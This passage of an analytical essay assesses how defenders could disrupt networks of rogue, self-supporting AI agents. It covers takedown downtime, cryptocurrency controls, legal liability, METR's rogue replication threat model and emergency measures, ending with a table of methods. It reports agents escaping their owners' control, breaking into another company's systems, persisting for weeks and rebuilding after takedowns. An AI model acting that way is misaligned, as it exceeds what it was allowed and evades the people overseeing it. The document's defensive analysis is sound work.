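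R ÷ (U + R).

A network that runs for 180 days before each takedown and takes 30 days to rebuild is down for 30 of every 210 days, or about 14% of the time. If an agent can rebuild it in one hour, it is down for one of every 4,321 hours, or about 0.02% of the time. To get back to 14%, defenders would have to take the network down after every six hours of operation.

The clinic botnet took two hours and 40 minutes to move, mostly because its operator was away. At that speed the network would still be down only about 0.06% of the time. These examples are only illustrative, but they show why a single large operation every few months would achieve much less against a network that agents maintain. The Dutch police's continuous removal of StealC servers is probably a better model.

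The calculation assumes that only labour slows rebuilding, but a network may also have lost infected machines, customers or money. If a takedown cost the agent from the previous section $2,000 in prepaid server rental, it would need more than 62 weeks to earn that back from the $32 a week it has left after its costs. If it couldn't restart without the money, a network that ran for 180 days between takedowns would be down about 71% of the time, even if reinstalling the software took a minute.

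Defenders should concentrate on whatever takes longest to replace. For a human botnet operator, that was often the infected machines, but for an agent it is more likely to be money, hardware or an account in someone's real name.

### Cryptocurrency and the DAO fork

Agents can't easily open bank accounts, so cutting off their cryptocurrency would be a powerful way to stop them. But Marino and Juels point out that nobody can normally freeze an account or reverse a payment on the main blockchains, and that it is hard to tell whether an agent or a person is behind a transaction.

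Companies that handle cryptocurrency still have some control over payments. Exchanges that convert it to ordinary money can demand identification. Companies that hold the keys to their customers' wallets can refuse payments. Issuers of stablecoins, tokens that keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar, can freeze individual holdings. Marino and Juels warn that agents could learn to choose exchanges and tokens with weaker rules, as human criminals do. Each such choice narrows the range of companies an agent can pay, though perhaps not by enough to matter.

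Their paper also describes harms that could outlast the agent. A smart contract can hold a reward and pay it automatically when certain conditions are met. An agent could use one to hire people who would never trust it to pay, or who don't know they are working for a machine. The offer would remain even if defenders then shut the agent down. Marino and Juels give the extreme example of a bounty for an assassination. That contract would need a reliable way to check that the assassination had happened, which isn't easy, but a fraudulent investment scheme could keep attracting victims without such a check.

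Some of the harm comes from mistakes. An agent called Lobstar Wilde mistakenly sent someone $450,000 worth of tokens instead of $100 worth. Marino and Juels suggest spending limits, wallets that need a second signature from a person, and smart contracts with an emergency stop. These work only if someone builds them in before the agent starts, so they would restrain careful owners more than hostile ones.

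Ethereum's users once undid a large theft. The DAO was an investment fund that ran on a smart contract, and in 2016 it raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. The contract sent out a withdrawal before it updated the balance, so a program could request the same money repeatedly. On 17 June that year, an attacker used this flaw to move about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million, into a second contract. The fund's rules prevented anyone from withdrawing it from there for several weeks.

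This gave Ethereum's developers time to write new software that moved the ether to a contract from which the investors could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted the software on 20 July, in an incompatible change known as a hard fork. Some users objected that no one was supposed to be able to rewrite a blockchain, and they continued with the old version, now called Ethereum Classic. The attacker kept the money on that version, and the community has been split ever since.

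Marino and Juels acknowledge this case as a gap in their claim that blockchain payments are irreversible, but the gap is small. The DAO held about 14% of all the ether in existence, the money stayed in place for weeks, and Ethereum was only a year old. Ethereum's users didn't agree to a similar rescue when an accident in November 2017 locked up more than 500,000 ether. They would be unlikely to rewrite the blockchain to empty an agent's wallet of a few thousand dollars, and the agent could have spent the money long before they decided.

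### Who would be liable, and who may act

The main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorization. Cohen and colleagues consider whether it could apply to a company whose agent breaks into someone else's system, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. No court has decided how to judge intent in such a case.

They argue that prosecutors could use the part of the law that covers reckless damage. A company that switches off a model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software and leaves it some connection to the outside world is taking a risk it should know about. Victims could also sue for their losses.

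I think this argument has a weak point, because the part of the law it relies on requires the access to be intentional, even if the damage is only reckless. A company could reply that it tried to keep the agents isolated and never wanted them to enter anyone's computer. The law also rules out civil suits under it for negligent software design, which is how many people would describe a faulty test environment.

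Cohen and colleagues point to Robert Morris, who released a self-spreading program in 1988 that disabled thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction even though the program caused the damage without further instructions from him. Morris had written the program to enter other people's machines, so his case closely resembles that of someone who launches an agent with orders to spread, but is much less like that of a company whose agents get out by accident.

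An executive order of 2 June 2026 tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecutions of people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to write down their reasons for every reduction in safeguards before a test starts. Such a record might help a company that had thought carefully about the risks, but it could hurt one that had identified a danger and gone ahead anyway.

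If an agent outlives its owner's control, there may be no one left to sue. Qu and colleagues consider giving such an agent a limited legal status, similar to a company's, so that a court could fine it and seize its funds. They recognize that people might use this status to escape responsibility, and want anyone who enabled or profited from the agent to remain liable. But a judgment against an agent would be of little use if no one could access its wallet.

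The same law limits who may act against a hostile agent. It exempts lawfully authorized work by police and intelligence agencies, but not work by security companies. A security company that broke into a server to delete an agent without the owner's permission could itself violate that law. The hosting company can normally switch off its own machine under its contract with the customer. For machines that belong to other people, investigators would probably need warrants under Rule 41, as they did for botnets, and help from other governments if the machines were abroad.

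A large enough incident would go to much more senior officials. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played a committee of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue agents. Such a committee could coordinate agencies and approach other governments. But an agent network could rebuild several times during one meeting, so the committee would need plans that companies and police could start on before it met.

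### Whether anyone could halt a rogue network

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) described a future in which agents copy themselves, earn money and run on many small, hidden groups of computers. METR thought authorities would find it impractical to shut these groups down. That argument depends on the agents staying hidden, but they would have to communicate and buy or rent hardware, and darknet administrators who did the same for years usually left a trace. The groups could limit the damage from one of them being found by avoiding contact with each other, but they would then lose much of the benefit of being a network.

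METR has since examined real agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that in early 2026 these agents could plausibly have started a small operation without permission, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a priority. The events at OpenAI that July fit this finding quite well. The agents carried on for weeks while nobody made a determined effort to stop them, and they lost most of their ability to work together once OpenAI did. But METR expected sturdier operations to become much more plausible within months, so the finding may already be out of date. It also applies only to agents on a company's own systems.

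Qu and colleagues accept that cloud companies and governments can make self-supporting agents rarer, but they don't think anyone can prevent them entirely, because agents can move between providers and countries. They are probably right, since botnets and darknet markets still exist after many years of takedowns. But takedowns can be useful without eliminating every agent. Most police work aims only to reduce crime, and ten independent agents that barely pay their bills would be a smaller problem than ten million. Qu and colleagues reply that even a few agents could do disproportionate harm. That is true of very capable agents, so their argument depends more on what each agent can do than on whether some survive.

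The most drastic proposals concern an AI that has already spread around the world and threatens human survival. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice. One is to detonate nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere or in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. He estimates that each explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would therefore take about 150 explosions.

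Nobody knows how much damage the pulse would do. A windowless building with metal walls can reduce it to a tenth of its strength, and data centres may be as well protected. The pulse would badly damage power grids and ordinary people's equipment, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. Vermeer concludes that the measure would make sense only if the AI threatened the survival of humanity or the US government, and perhaps not even then.

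Vermeer's other two options are shutting down the global internet and releasing specialized AI programs to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for resources. The internet has too many routes and operators for one country to shut it down reliably, and people would need it to organize a response. The hunting programs don't exist yet and might also get out of control. He finds none of the three options dependable and thinks prevention matters most.

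His paper doesn't show that ordinary agent networks would be unstoppable, because he deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre and assumes an AI that can survive without people to maintain it. Defenders have many easier options against a network that has to rent machines and buy electricity. They gradually lose those options as the network spreads, which is a strong argument for acting early and agreeing in advance who will do what.

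Glassworm had a reputation for being "unkillable" until CrowdStrike and its partners cut it off in one coordinated strike, which is a reason to doubt claims about unstoppable networks. A permanent blockchain record doesn't make the rest of a network permanent. The takedown is weaker evidence that capable agents could be stopped, because it relied on knowing every place where the malware would look for orders. The better reason for optimism is that agents need to keep paying for scarce hardware, whereas Glassworm's bots ran on their victims' computers.

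The table separates refusing service from seizing servers because a supplier can refuse service without involving a court. A "self-supporting" agent pays for its own open-weight model and servers.

| Method | Condition it relies on | Whether agent networks meet it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing domains and servers | Members need a server they can't quickly replace | Rarely for meeting places; more often for scarce hardware | A short interruption unless the hardware is hard to replace |
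| Refusing models, hosting or payment | Suppliers can recognize the network and act together | Most agents today; fewer of the self-supporting ones | The best option for now, but it needs constant repetition |
| Sinkholing and false peers | Members have few ways to find each other and need orders to act | Only partly, since agents can search and carry on alone | Would disrupt cooperation but might not stop the harm |
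| Covert takeover | Members trust an account or key that police can capture | Yes, if there is a coordinator or shared instruction file | Good for gathering evidence; uncertain as a way to halt the network |
| Remote removal | Defenders can reach every copy and delete it | Often on known rented machines; not for hidden copies or backups | Would work on the machines defenders find |
| Arrest | The network needs a particular person | Most criminal networks today; not self-supporting agents | Useful while a person pays, directs or holds the keys |
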